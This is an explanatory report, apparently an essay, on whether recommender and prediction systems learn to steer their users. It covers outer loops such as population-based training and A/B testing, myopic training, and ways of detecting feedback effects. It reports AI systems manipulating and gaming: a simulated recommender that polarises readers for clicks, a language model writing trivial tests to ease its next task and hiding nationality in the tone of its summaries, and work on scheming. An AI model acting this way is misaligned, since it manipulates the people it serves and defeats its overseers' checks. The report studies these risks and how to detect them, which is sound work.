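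The method also does not prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulation by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users become more interested in whatever they see. All three baselines changed preferences less than ordinary training did, without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none eliminated the change. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because users saw the same topics more often. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are mostly harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. This condition would fail if, for example, the articles a user already finds most interesting were also the most likely to radicalise them.

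### Retraining as a test

Drawing the right diagram requires knowing what the system responds to, which Kenton and colleagues propose to find out by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Their simplest example is a mouse on ice that can step left or right, with cheese usually on the right. The mouse normally moves in the direction it chooses, so it chooses right. If the ice made it slip the opposite way most of the time, a mouse that had learned this would choose left.

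To test a recommender, engineers would change how people react to recommendations, retrain the system, and check whether its policy changes. Retraining is needed because most recommenders don't adapt after training. By this definition, the agent is usually the whole training process, not the finished program. Engineers can't directly control how real people react, so the test is most practical in a simulation.

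A second experiment shows whether changing users is the system's goal or a means to another goal. Engineers repeat the test after breaking the link between users' opinions and clicks. If the policy no longer depends on how opinions react, the system was responding to opinions only because they led to clicks.

The test can expose mistakes in a diagram. In actor-critic learning, one component (the critic) predicts the reward for each action, and another (the actor) uses those predictions to choose actions. If a diagram treats only the critic as making decisions, it shows no incentive to influence the world, even though the two components together do influence it to gain reward. Someone could make the same mistake when diagramming a recommender that has separate components for predicting clicks and ranking posts.

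### Does the test separate steering from adapting?

Suppose a reader clicks on 40% of sport stories and 30% of politics stories, and each politics story raises the reader's click rate for later politics stories by 5 percentage points. Over ten stories, showing only sport earns 4 clicks on average, while showing only politics earns 5.25. A recommender that plans ahead shows politics, and one that only tracks the reader's current tastes shows sport. The test separates them in this case because, if politics stories stop affecting the reader, the planner switches to sport after retraining while the tracker keeps showing sport.

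Now suppose that politics stories have no effect, but each sport story lowers the reader's interest in sport by 5 points. After three sport stories the click rate for sport is 25%, so the tracker should switch to politics. If it could observe tastes directly, it could keep its policy of showing whichever topic the reader currently prefers. But recommenders usually see only past clicks, so retraining teaches the tracker to show politics after a run of sport. Its policy has changed in response to how stories affect people, although it never chose a story for that effect.

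A policy that doesn't change is therefore good evidence against steering, but either kind of system could have one that does. Kenton and colleagues nevertheless propose such a change as a test for goal-directed influence, reasoning that only a system that adapts in this way can be trying to influence something. That rules out steering by a system that doesn't adapt, but it doesn't show that every system that adapts is steering. They also warn that their method of identifying agents can produce false positives unless several strong assumptions hold.

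*User Tampering* offers a more specific comparison. It counts a recommender as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, the recommender makes a different recommendation than the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. This test still misclassifies the tracker, because the tracker recommends politics after three sport stories but would recommend more sport in a world where nobody tired of it.

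A better comparison would keep the reader's present tastes, including any effects of past stories, and remove only the effect of the next recommendation on future tastes. The planner would then switch from politics to sport, and the tracker's choice would stay the same. Path-specific objectives build this comparison into training. The comparison requires a model of the reader's tastes, which is harder to obtain than a record of clicks.

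### A recommender that polarises first

*User Tampering* tests in a simulation whether a learner would find a steering strategy. A recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns one point per click. It knows only how many stories it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked. There are five types of user, with these initial chances of clicking:

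| User | Left-wing story | Centrist story | Right-wing story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing story, their chance of clicking on left-wing stories is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the chance can't exceed 75%. Seeing a left-wing story has the same effect on a right-wing user's chance of clicking on right-wing stories, but nothing polarises centrists. The rule simplifies a research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

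Under this rule, steering users can get a system many more clicks. If each right-wing story multiplied a strong left user's click rate on left-wing stories by exactly 1.1, seven of them would raise that rate from 40% to the 75% limit. Those seven stories would get about 0.7 clicks and the remaining 23, all left-wing, about 17, for a total of nearly 18. Showing only left-wing stories would get 12.

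The recommender learns by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward of each choice in each situation. Commercial systems use versions based on neural networks, but the simple version provably converges to the best policy, so it would find a strategy of steering users if one were best. Future clicks count almost as much as immediate ones, losing 0.1% of their value with each step of delay.

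Over 10,000 test runs for each type of user, the trained recommender followed three phases with left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of a run, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist stories, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing stories, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing stories, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it gave centrists the centrist stories they already preferred. The same phases appeared with types of user that were not in its training, such as one who clicked on 50% of left-wing stories and 5% of everything else.

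The policy counts as steering even under the stricter comparison, because its second phase would only lose clicks if stories had no effect on preferences. Within the simulation, the policy is evidence of selection as well as of influence and incentive, because training produced the behaviour and did so again when the experimenters repeated the training.

The clicks alone would not have revealed this, because a much simpler policy earned a similar reward. That policy recommended at random for the first ten steps and then kept to the source with the best click rate. It also polarised some users by accident, since about a third of its random stories came from the opposing side. The simulation shows what a capable learner does if people polarise in a particular way, but it does not show whether real users do.

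### Did the system intend the change?

Another test fixes an outcome instead of changing how people react. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided the outcome were guaranteed under that action. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so the car's destruction is a side effect.

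This definition requires the same path in the diagram as an instrumental control incentive, but it concerns the reasons for a particular policy. The polarising recommender should skip its second phase if its users were going to become more partisan anyway, so it intends to polarise them. The tracker that bores its reader with sport would make the same choices if the boredom were guaranteed, so it doesn't intend the boredom. The definition therefore correctly classifies a case that the retraining test gets wrong.

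The answer still depends on which variables the diagram includes. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can get every user to watch either by matching their taste in comedy or drama or by showing them addictive content. Both policies earn the full score, and both intentionally cause people to watch. Their diagram has no variable for how addictive content affects users, so it can't show whether the recommender intends that effect.

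Ward and colleagues apply the definition without knowing a system's goals by fixing an outcome and checking whether the system's behaviour changes. They use earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the far end of the level kept running to the end even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course.

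The behavioural test can also mislead. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It probably refused because the added sentence made the request look more dangerous, but a naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how. A reliable test has to hold the outcome fixed without changing anything else the system responds to.

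Later research has tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) does this by testing how well a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it maximises a given score. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective, partly because the same behaviour fits goals described at different levels of detail. The behaviour of a recommender that polarises readers to gain clicks, for example, fits both "gain clicks" and "gain clicks from partisan readers". They also object that these measures treat a system as the only agent in its environment, when real systems deal with people who respond to them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on what observers can infer about an AI system's decisions from its behaviour.

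A system may also fail to steer because it lacks the ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem by combining tests of behaviour with probes, which check whether information about a goal can be read from a model's internal activity. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a set of test tasks for language-model agents, compares how often agents take a certain kind of permitted action when it would help with the task and when it would not. Since the agents have permission in both cases, a difference points to the action's usefulness as the reason for taking it. A similar test for a recommender would allow it two ways of influencing readers, only one of which led to more clicks.

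## Can a system built to be short-sighted still learn to change its users?

The extra clicks from changing a reader's tastes usually come later, when the reader returns. A myopic learner is trained to maximise only its immediate score, so it should have no incentive to change those tastes. In reinforcement learning, engineers use a discount factor, γ, to set how much later rewards count. The learner maximises its current reward, plus γ times the next reward, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. If γ is zero, giving up one click today for two tomorrow lowers this total. Ordinary supervised learning is also myopic, since each update reduces the error on the current cases.

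Myopia doesn't stop a system from learning to make changes that are rewarded within a single step. If a headline makes a reader angry and the anger produces a click on the same page, a myopic learner is rewarded just as any other learner would be. For slower changes, myopia seems like a simple and complete solution, and Krueger and colleagues tested whether it works.

On the news site, the recommender has an incentive to drive moderates away as long as they are harder to predict. Making the recommender myopic leaves that incentive in place but makes it, in Krueger and colleagues' terms, "hidden" rather than "revealed". Researchers often hide incentives in this way. For example, they keep a model's final exam out of its training data because the model could score perfectly by memorising the answers. But a change in the training method may reveal a hidden incentive, and the learner may then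 pursue it, even though the scoring is the same as before.

### Two tests of short-sightedness

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, with nothing to base its predictions on. Both numbers average zero, and the second always has a variance of 1. In the version worked through here, the first also has a variance of 1, unless the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly zero. The loss is the sum of the two squared errors.

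| Prediction for the second number | Loss on the first number | Loss on the second number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Just above 0.5, first step | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Just above 0.5, every later step | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The best prediction for any single step is zero for both numbers. A learner that steers incurs an extra loss of 0.25 at each step to reduce its loss at the next by 1. Ordinary training by gradient descent passes this test because it moves each prediction towards the observed numbers, which average zero, without accounting for the prediction's effect on the next step.

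The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating reduces the agent's current reward by 1/2 and increases its reward at the next step by 1.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward at the current step, but an agent that always defects averages −1/2 a step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The experimenters want the agent to defect, because an agent that cooperates is giving up immediate reward to improve its own future circumstances, as a recommender does when it shows a story that few people click in order to change what they click later. The agent can't observe its previous move, and its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with γ at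 zero using REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely when a higher reward follows it. These agents learned to defect and so passed the test.

### An outer loop that copies the best performers

Population-based training runs many learners side by side. After a set number of ordinary training steps, called the interval, it ranks the learners and overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The ordinary training is the inner loop, and the ranking and copying form an outer loop.

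When Krueger and colleagues added this outer loop, large populations often failed both tests, although the inner loop was as short-sighted as before. Failures became more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to steer strongly, and a short interval gives the outer loop more opportunities to copy it.

The first test shows how this can happen without any learner planning ahead. The outer loop ranks learners by their loss on the last step of the interval. Suppose each learner draws its own random numbers. A learner that has been predicting 0.5 for the second number then has about a 45% chance of matching the best fifth of honest learners and an 11% chance of falling among the worst fifth, so it is much more likely to be copied than removed.

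Agents in the dilemma cooperated even when the interval was a single step, which made the outer loop's horizon no longer than the inner loop's. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to correlation between an agent's past and present moves. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated one step ago, so it now receives the reward for that earlier move. Ranking agents by their current reward therefore favours those that habitually cooperate.

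They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2, the highest reward, so the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector earns −1/2. The outer loop then replaces the original with the copy, which changes nothing because both defect. From then on both earn −1/2 while the three cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop replaces the defectors with copies of cooperators, one at a time.

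A longer horizon can also reveal the incentive without population-based training. In a control experiment, Krueger and colleagues replaced that training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval, and agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

### A failure with no outer loop

Q-learning can fail the dilemma without any outer loop. With γ at zero, it averages the immediate rewards received for each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. The agents in this experiment chose at random 10% of the time. In three of the first five runs, they kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

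That proportion overstates how common the failure is. In the full set of 30 runs, which includes those five, 10 agents mostly cooperated. These agents also needed a start that favoured cooperation, in which Krueger and colleagues set the previous move to "cooperate" and gave each agent one artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −1/2. Without such a start, every agent learned to defect. The experiment shows that a learner with γ at zero can fail, but gives little evidence of how often one would.

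The cause is again the correlation between past and present actions. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But its moves come in runs. During a run of cooperation, cooperating earns 0 almost every time, and during a run of defection, defecting earns −1/2. The average for each move is therefore close to what the agent would earn by always making that move, which is higher for cooperation.

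An agent that is mostly cooperating sometimes defects at random and earns 1/2, which raises its average reward for defecting. If that average rises above its average for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting. Repeated defections then lower the average for defecting, and the agent goes back to cooperating. In the runs that failed, both averages stayed near −0.07.

Theory supports this account. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about value-based learners, such as Q-learners, in environments that respond to the learner's own policy. These learners can't settle on a policy that stops looking best once they adopt it. Constant cooperation is such a policy, because once an agent always cooperates, defecting would bring more reward. The closest a Q-learner could come to constant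 cooperation is roughly to hover between cooperating and defecting.

Economists have found a similar effect between separate learners, such as the pricing programs of two rival shops. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) show in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that independent Q-learners can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because errors in their estimates become correlated. The effect disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, including actions it rarely takes.

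Whether the cooperation lasts is less clear. Krueger and colleagues still saw it when they extended their runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, but they did not prove that it was permanent. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that cooperation between two Q-learners eventually breaks down if they keep exploring, though this can take extremely long when γ is high. Their setting has two players and different update rules, so the proof doesn't directly apply to Krueger and colleagues' runs. In practice, cooperation that lasts as long as the system is in use is as serious a failure as permanent cooperation.

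*Scheming AIs* (2023), an analysis of how AI systems might deceive their trainers, uses these experiments to distinguish two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the unit designers choose, such as one recommendation. The incentivised episode is the span over which training penalises a system for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Setting γ to zero fixes the intuitive episode at one step, but the incentivised episode depends on the whole training process, including any outer loop. *Scheming AIs* therefore recommends examining that process closely and testing it experimentally.

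### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next looked for the same effect in the simulated news site that Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. At each step a user visits, and a small neural network predicts which article the user will choose and puts one article at the top of the page. The top article makes that type of user more interested in its topic. It also changes their loyalty to the site, depending on how interested they already were, and more loyal types visit more often. The recommender can therefore change both its users' interests and the mix of users who visit.

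The experimenters ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners on separate copies of the site. They repeated every trial with an outer loop that ranked the learners by accuracy every ten steps and copied the best. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of visitors changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and more in total. After a few hundred steps, a site's visitors were typically all of one type.

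More accurate recommenders change these users faster anyway, so learners should be compared at the same accuracy. Learners with the outer loop caused less change than those without it when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. But the smaller change at low accuracy may simply be because learners with the outer loop reached those levels sooner, when users had had less time to change.

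The extra change above 60% is reasonable evidence of selection for steering, but it isn't conclusive, because an outer loop that copies accurate learners also favours good prediction. A stricter control would rank the learners by their accuracy on a fixed sample of users whom no recommender had influenced. Selection for steering would be the likely cause if the extra change then disappeared, while faster learning would be a better explanation if it remained.

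### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and at every step each learner moves to the next copy. If there are more copies than steps between rankings, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop ranks them. A learner that cooperates therefore improves the next learner's circumstances instead of its own. Because the outer loop ranks learners against each other, this lowers the cooperating learner's chance of being copied.

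In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of only ten agents with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learner cooperated most of the time once swapping was added, because an agent's reward no longer depended on its own previous move.

Swapping didn't work on the simulated news site. When combined with the outer loop, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed. Without the outer loop, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies of the site become different over time. One copy might end up with mostly cycling fans and another with mostly football fans, so a recommender that has learned to serve one audience predicts badly when swapped to the other. In the two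 simple tests, by contrast, the best short-sighted behaviour is the same in every copy.

Later experiments applied short-sighted training to language models. In one, *MONA* had a model write test cases for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which made its next task easier. The model stopped doing this when the reward for the code no longer affected how it learned to write tests. It then scored lower on its own tests but higher on independent ones.

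Short-sighted training works only if the immediate reward doesn't itself depend on later outcomes. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without naming the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each one from the summary alone. Nationality was a useful predictor in the data, and under ordinary training the model learned to convey it through the tone of its summaries. Short-sighted training prevented this, but the hidden signals returned when *MONA* scored each summary by the decision that a separate, fixed model made from it.

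### What an invented world can show

Krueger and colleagues wrote the rules by which the learner influences its surroundings in all of their environments. Like the simulation of polarised readers, their experiments show whether a training method will produce a learner that exploits this influence, not whether real users respond that way. An invented world has an advantage over a real one for this test, because the experimenters know exactly what the learner would do if it ignored its influence.

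Applying the results to a real platform requires assumptions about how large the benefit of steering users is and how soon it arrives. In the first test, steering gives up some reward now and returns four times as much at the next step. A real change in taste might take months and raise clicks by a fraction of a percent, while other changes in the audience obscure it. An outer loop that ranks systems every week would miss most of that benefit. The news simulation is somewhat more realistic, but its results held only when the starting mix of users was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

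### Do firms run an outer loop?

Online firms routinely compare versions of their systems in A/B tests and keep those that score best. According to Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, platforms such as Facebook run thousands of these tests every day. If each user stays in the same group throughout a test, a version that changes its users also benefits from the change. The longer the test, the more of that benefit counts towards the version's score.

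This has affected product decisions in Google's search advertising. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured changes in users' willingness to click on ads. One group of users saw a new version of the ads every day for months. Each day, Google also showed the new version to a second group, freshly chosen from people who otherwise nearly always saw the old one. Both groups saw the same ads on any day, so a difference in their clicks came from what they had seen before.

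Users became less likely to click on ads after seeing poor ones, and more likely after seeing good ones. Google changed its ad ranking in 2011 to account for this, and cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. The change was steering in this report's sense, because Google improved its results partly by making people more willing to look at ads. All three claims hold here, with people doing the selecting. Few users would object to this steering, and showing more ads would have looked better in short tests, so in this case the longer horizon improved the product.

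Google also built models that predict these long-term changes from short-term measurements and used them to judge new experiments. This has the same effect as the outcome-based approval in *MONA*, because even a brief test then rewards a version for its expected long-term effect on users.

At YouTube, language models now run much of the outer loop. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that propose changes to the video recommender, train the new versions and test promising ones on live traffic. Human engineers supply the initial idea and review the final results. The recommender learns from a reward based on what happens within a single session, but the outer loop has a longer horizon because it selects for company metrics that can take days or weeks to respond. The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with at most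 about ten for human engineers.

The agents can also rewrite the reward. In one case they used only live results to adjust four of its settings in two weeks, after engineers had tried for months without success. The new settings raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the winning versions changed what viewers wanted or better served their existing tastes.

Other firms are building similar systems. *AgentX* (2026) describes one at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou that uses A/B test results as its reward. In three weeks it turned 374 ideas into 10 changes ready to launch, which together raised time spent in the app by 0.561%. The system rejects changes that breach limits on other metrics, and people review its work. *A/B Agent* (2026) tests strategies written by an AI agent on 10% of live traffic in each round. Limits on metrics cover only what the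 firm measures, so a gradual change in users' tastes could go unnoticed.

Managers' decisions can act as an outer loop too. In 2020, Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and showed those posts less prominently. As Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, the change worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which left more of these posts in the feed but did not reduce visits, and Facebook approved it. A company spokesman said that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. The episode is good evidence of selection for frequent visits, but only weak evidence of selection for changing users, since they may have been responding to tastes they already had.

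The importance of this kind of selection is uncertain. *Scheming AIs* notes that researchers who keep whatever works are also an outer loop, but judges such loops much weaker than gradient descent. A firm compares relatively few versions, whereas gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters repeatedly. That comparison may understate the risk when the outer loop can change the reward, as it can at YouTube, because a single choice between two rewards then determines what gradient descent will optimise for every user.

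A firm could also weaken the incentive by adapting Google's method. It would choose between versions using only the group whose members it replaces each day, so that a version gets almost no credit for lasting changes in its users. This is a form of context swapping, but it should avoid the problem that arose on the simulated news site, because each day's users come from a common pool that has mostly seen the old version. However, the firm would also ignore beneficial changes, including the one that led Google to show fewer ads.

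## Can an outsider tell whether the system caused the change?

Google could measure how its adverts changed users because it decided what each group saw. Researchers and regulators outside a firm usually have only records of what users did, and have to work out from them why behaviour changed.

### Detecting a shift without its cause

Companies often monitor their models with drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when recent data differ from older data. This difference is called drift or distribution shift. An alarm shows that the data changed but not why, and the users may not have changed. As Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, the same shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data.

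Suppose the news site shows one political story a day to 100 readers. Half of them are keen on politics and click 20% of the time, and the other half click 10% of the time, so the overall click rate is 15%. A month later it is 20%. Any of four changes would produce that figure:

- An election raises every reader's click rate by 5 percentage points.
- The site's earlier political stories raise every reader's click rate by 5 points.
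- The less keen readers stop visiting.
- The recommender starts showing the story only to the keen readers.

In the last case nobody's interests have changed. An outsider could detect the departures and the new targeting from logs that identify readers and record what each one saw, because each reader's click rates would be the same as before. The logs wouldn't distinguish the election's effect from that of earlier stories, since in both cases the same readers click more often on the same kind of story. One cause can also lead to another. An election raises clicks on politics, a recommender trained on those clicks shows more politics, and readers who dislike politics leave.

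It can be hard to tell from lending records whether a lender's system caused a rise in recorded defaults. Fybish and Susnjak describe two feedback loops that can run at once. A lender sees repayment only on the loans it approved, and its interest rates affect who defaults. The rise could come from either loop, or from a recession.

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, classify shifts by which part of a causal model has changed.

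| Type of drift | What changes | Example on the news site |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | How often each value of a starting variable occurs | Younger readers arrive |
| Endogenous | How a variable depends on its causes | The recommender picks a different audience for political stories |
| Target | How the predicted outcome depends on its direct causes | Readers respond more strongly to the same stories |
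| Confounder | A variable that affects both an input and the outcome | An election raises interest in politics, which affects what readers see and what they click |
| Structural | Which variables affect which | The site introduces phone alerts, which start to affect clicks |

In the simulations, the five types left different patterns in the data, so the data can offer clues. But different types can produce similar shifts, and if nobody recorded the confounder, observational data alone can't show whether the direct effect of an input has stayed the same. The categories also don't identify what caused a shift. If readers respond more strongly to the same stories, that is target drift whether the election or the feed caused it.

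### Alternating the predictions

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a method called CheckerBoard that tests specifically for shifts caused by predictions. For a while, a fixed pattern replaces the model's own predictions, much as in an A/B test. One of their examples is a lender whose approvals attract more applicants like those it has just approved. Such a lender could apply the method in three steps:

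1. It divides applicants into a lower and an upper income band. For 1,000 applications it predicts that everyone in the lower band will repay and everyone in the upper band will default. It swaps the two predictions for the next 1,000, and keeps swapping.
2. In each block of 1,000, it compares the first 100 applications with the last 100. It calculates how the density of cases changed where the pattern's predictions were correct, and separately where they were wrong.
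3. It collects these changes from all the blocks and applies a statistical test, the Mann-Whitney U test, to check whether one set tends to be larger than the other.

If approvals attract similar applicants, reliable borrowers become more common in whichever band the lender currently expects to repay, and the trend reverses after each swap. A trend with an outside cause, such as rising incomes, continues through the swaps, so over many blocks it should affect correct and incorrect predictions about equally.

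Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method mainly on artificial data with one feature and two classes. They ran each setting 50 times, with 100,000 cases per run. When predictions had no effect on later cases, the method still raised an alarm in 0 to 20% of runs, depending on the setting. They consider this rate low, but the test's threshold was 1%, so the worst settings produced far more false alarms than expected. Often only one of the two classes triggered the alarm. Requiring both classes to trigger it would probably remove many false alarms, but it would also miss feedback that affects only one class.

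The method also misses weak feedback. In one set of runs, each correct prediction made similar cases slightly rarer. The alarm rate was 10% with no feedback and 4% with the weakest feedback, so alarms did not distinguish the two. The rate rose to 50% when feedback was ten times stronger than the weakest level, and to 100% when it was a hundred times stronger. Longer blocks help because they give feedback more time to build up, but they also leave more time for outside changes to interfere. If a group of cases drifts from one band to the other within a block for reasons unrelated to the predictions, the method can raise a false alarm.

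A firm would rarely hand all its decisions to an arbitrary pattern, so the experimenters gave some of the cases to an ordinary model. Detection weakened as the model's share grew. When the model predicted at random, detection fell little until the model handled more than 75% of cases. When it used a fixed cutoff, detection was noticeably worse at just 25%, because the model's influence soon brought the population to a stable state in which the data no longer shifted. A system that has been running for years may therefore be hard to test this way, even if its influence is large.

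On the same kind of data, ADWIN, an ordinary detector that monitors incoming cases, reliably detected the shift caused by the fixed-cutoff model unless the feedback was very weak. It was more sensitive than CheckerBoard, but it can't tell whether the model or something else caused a shift. DDM, another ordinary detector, monitors a model's errors. It never detected the shift, because the feedback didn't raise the error rate and sometimes lowered it. Error monitors are therefore a poor safeguard against steering, which by definition improves the system's score.

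No real dataset with a known amount of this feedback exists, so the experimenters added artificial feedback to three real ones. In the drinking-water and loan data, CheckerBoard almost always detected all but the weakest feedback. It failed on the credit-card fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases are fraudulent. Nobody has shown that it works on a live system, and using it there would require deliberately giving some people wrong predictions, which may be unethical in lending or medicine. An outsider would also need the operator's cooperation, since only the operator can replace the predictions.

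### When logs can separate a prediction's effect

CheckerBoard measures change within a block, so it would miss an effect that is complete as soon as the prediction is made. A higher interest rate, for example, may raise a borrower's risk of default from the first day of the loan. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when ordinary logs are enough to measure such effects. They want to know the expected outcome for a person with features x if the system gave that person a different prediction, ŷ. This is written E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)], where "do" means setting the prediction directly instead of observing which predictions people happen to receive.

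They prove that the question can't be answered from logs in general if the features fully determine the prediction. Suppose a borrower's missed payments equal 2x + 0.5ŷ, where x is debt and ŷ is the predicted risk, which affects the interest rate. If the lender always predicts ŷ = 4x, missed payments come to 4x. The logs then fit both 4x + 0ŷ, in which the prediction has no effect, and 0x + 1ŷ, in which only the prediction has an effect. The logs can't distinguish these formulas because, as in the coin example, they never contain two borrowers with the same debt and different predictions.

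Randomness in the predictions solves the problem. If the lender adds a small random amount to each prediction, borrowers with equal debts receive different rates, and comparing their payments shows the effect of the rate. An outsider can then draw conclusions from the logs, but only about predictions that such borrowers had some chance of receiving. Some systems already add noise to protect privacy, but regulation generally stops lenders from setting interest rates at random.

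Without randomness, the analyst has to assume something about the form of the effects. Suppose the lender's model predicts ŷ = 4x + x², and missed payments then equal 4x + 0.5x². If debt itself has only a straight-line effect, the curved part must come from the prediction, so the prediction's coefficient is 0.5 and debt's is 4 − 0.5 × 4, or 2. If debt has a curved effect of its own, this calculation gives the wrong answer, and the analyst can't detect the mistake from the logs.

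An outsider can also test for an effect when predictions take only a few values. People just above and just below a cutoff are nearly identical but receive different predictions, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff is evidence that the prediction had an effect. The Wisconsin schools used predictions of this kind to flag students at risk of not graduating. The comparison gives little evidence about people far from the cutoff unless the effects of the features and the prediction add together.

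Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on US census data with simulated effects. They fitted a model to both the features and the recorded predictions, then checked how well it predicted outcomes under a very different predictor. It did about as well as a model trained on data from the new predictor if the recorded predictions were slightly random, rounded, or more complicated than the direct effect of the features. But when the predictions were an exact straight-line function of the features, as the direct effect was, including them made the results worse than leaving them out. The fitted model estimated the predictions' effect as 1 + α, when the true effect was α. By that formula, an outsider would find an effect of 1 from these logs even if the predictions had no influence.

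All of this requires a record of the predictions, which few public datasets include. It also assumes that predictions don't change who uses the system and that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person. Neither assumption is safe for a news feed, where readers may leave the site or share stories with friends.

### Swapping display positions

An investigator can avoid some of these problems by asking how much a firm could influence people through one simple action. Performative power is the largest effect the firm could have through any action available to it, so the measured effect of any one of those actions is a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues apply this reasoning to the order in which a platform displays items.

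Suppose a platform scores every item and shows the two highest-scoring ones in order on a page with two slots. Swapping them for a viewer changes how likely that viewer is to choose the item that was originally first. The average change across viewers is the causal effect of position, β. The platform could adjust its scores to swap the items for everyone, so its performative power P is at least β. Extending the effect from individual viewers to the whole population assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another chooses.

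Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with an estimate for search adverts by the economists Narayanan and Kalyanam. Search engines rank adverts by a score, so adverts with almost equal scores can end up in different slots. The economists compared such adverts and found that moving from the second slot to the first raised clicks per showing by 0.0048, a 21% increase on the second slot's average of about 0.023. The search engine's performative power over these clicks is therefore at least 0.0048.

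Because the calculation leaves out the firm's goals, it can't show that the firm gains from moving clicks, or that anyone is harmed.

### A browser experiment on search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how a result's position on Google and Bing affects the clicks it gets, without either company's help. Their case study was the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page and displayed its own in prominent boxes, so the dispute was partly about how many clicks such changes redirect.

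The experimenters wrote a Chrome extension called Powermeter. When a participant searched, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, chose an arrangement at random and displayed the results. It could swap two of the top three results or hide adverts and shopping boxes, but never added anything. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites visited. Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after the experimenters removed unreliable records and each person's first four days of data. Almost 99% were on Google.

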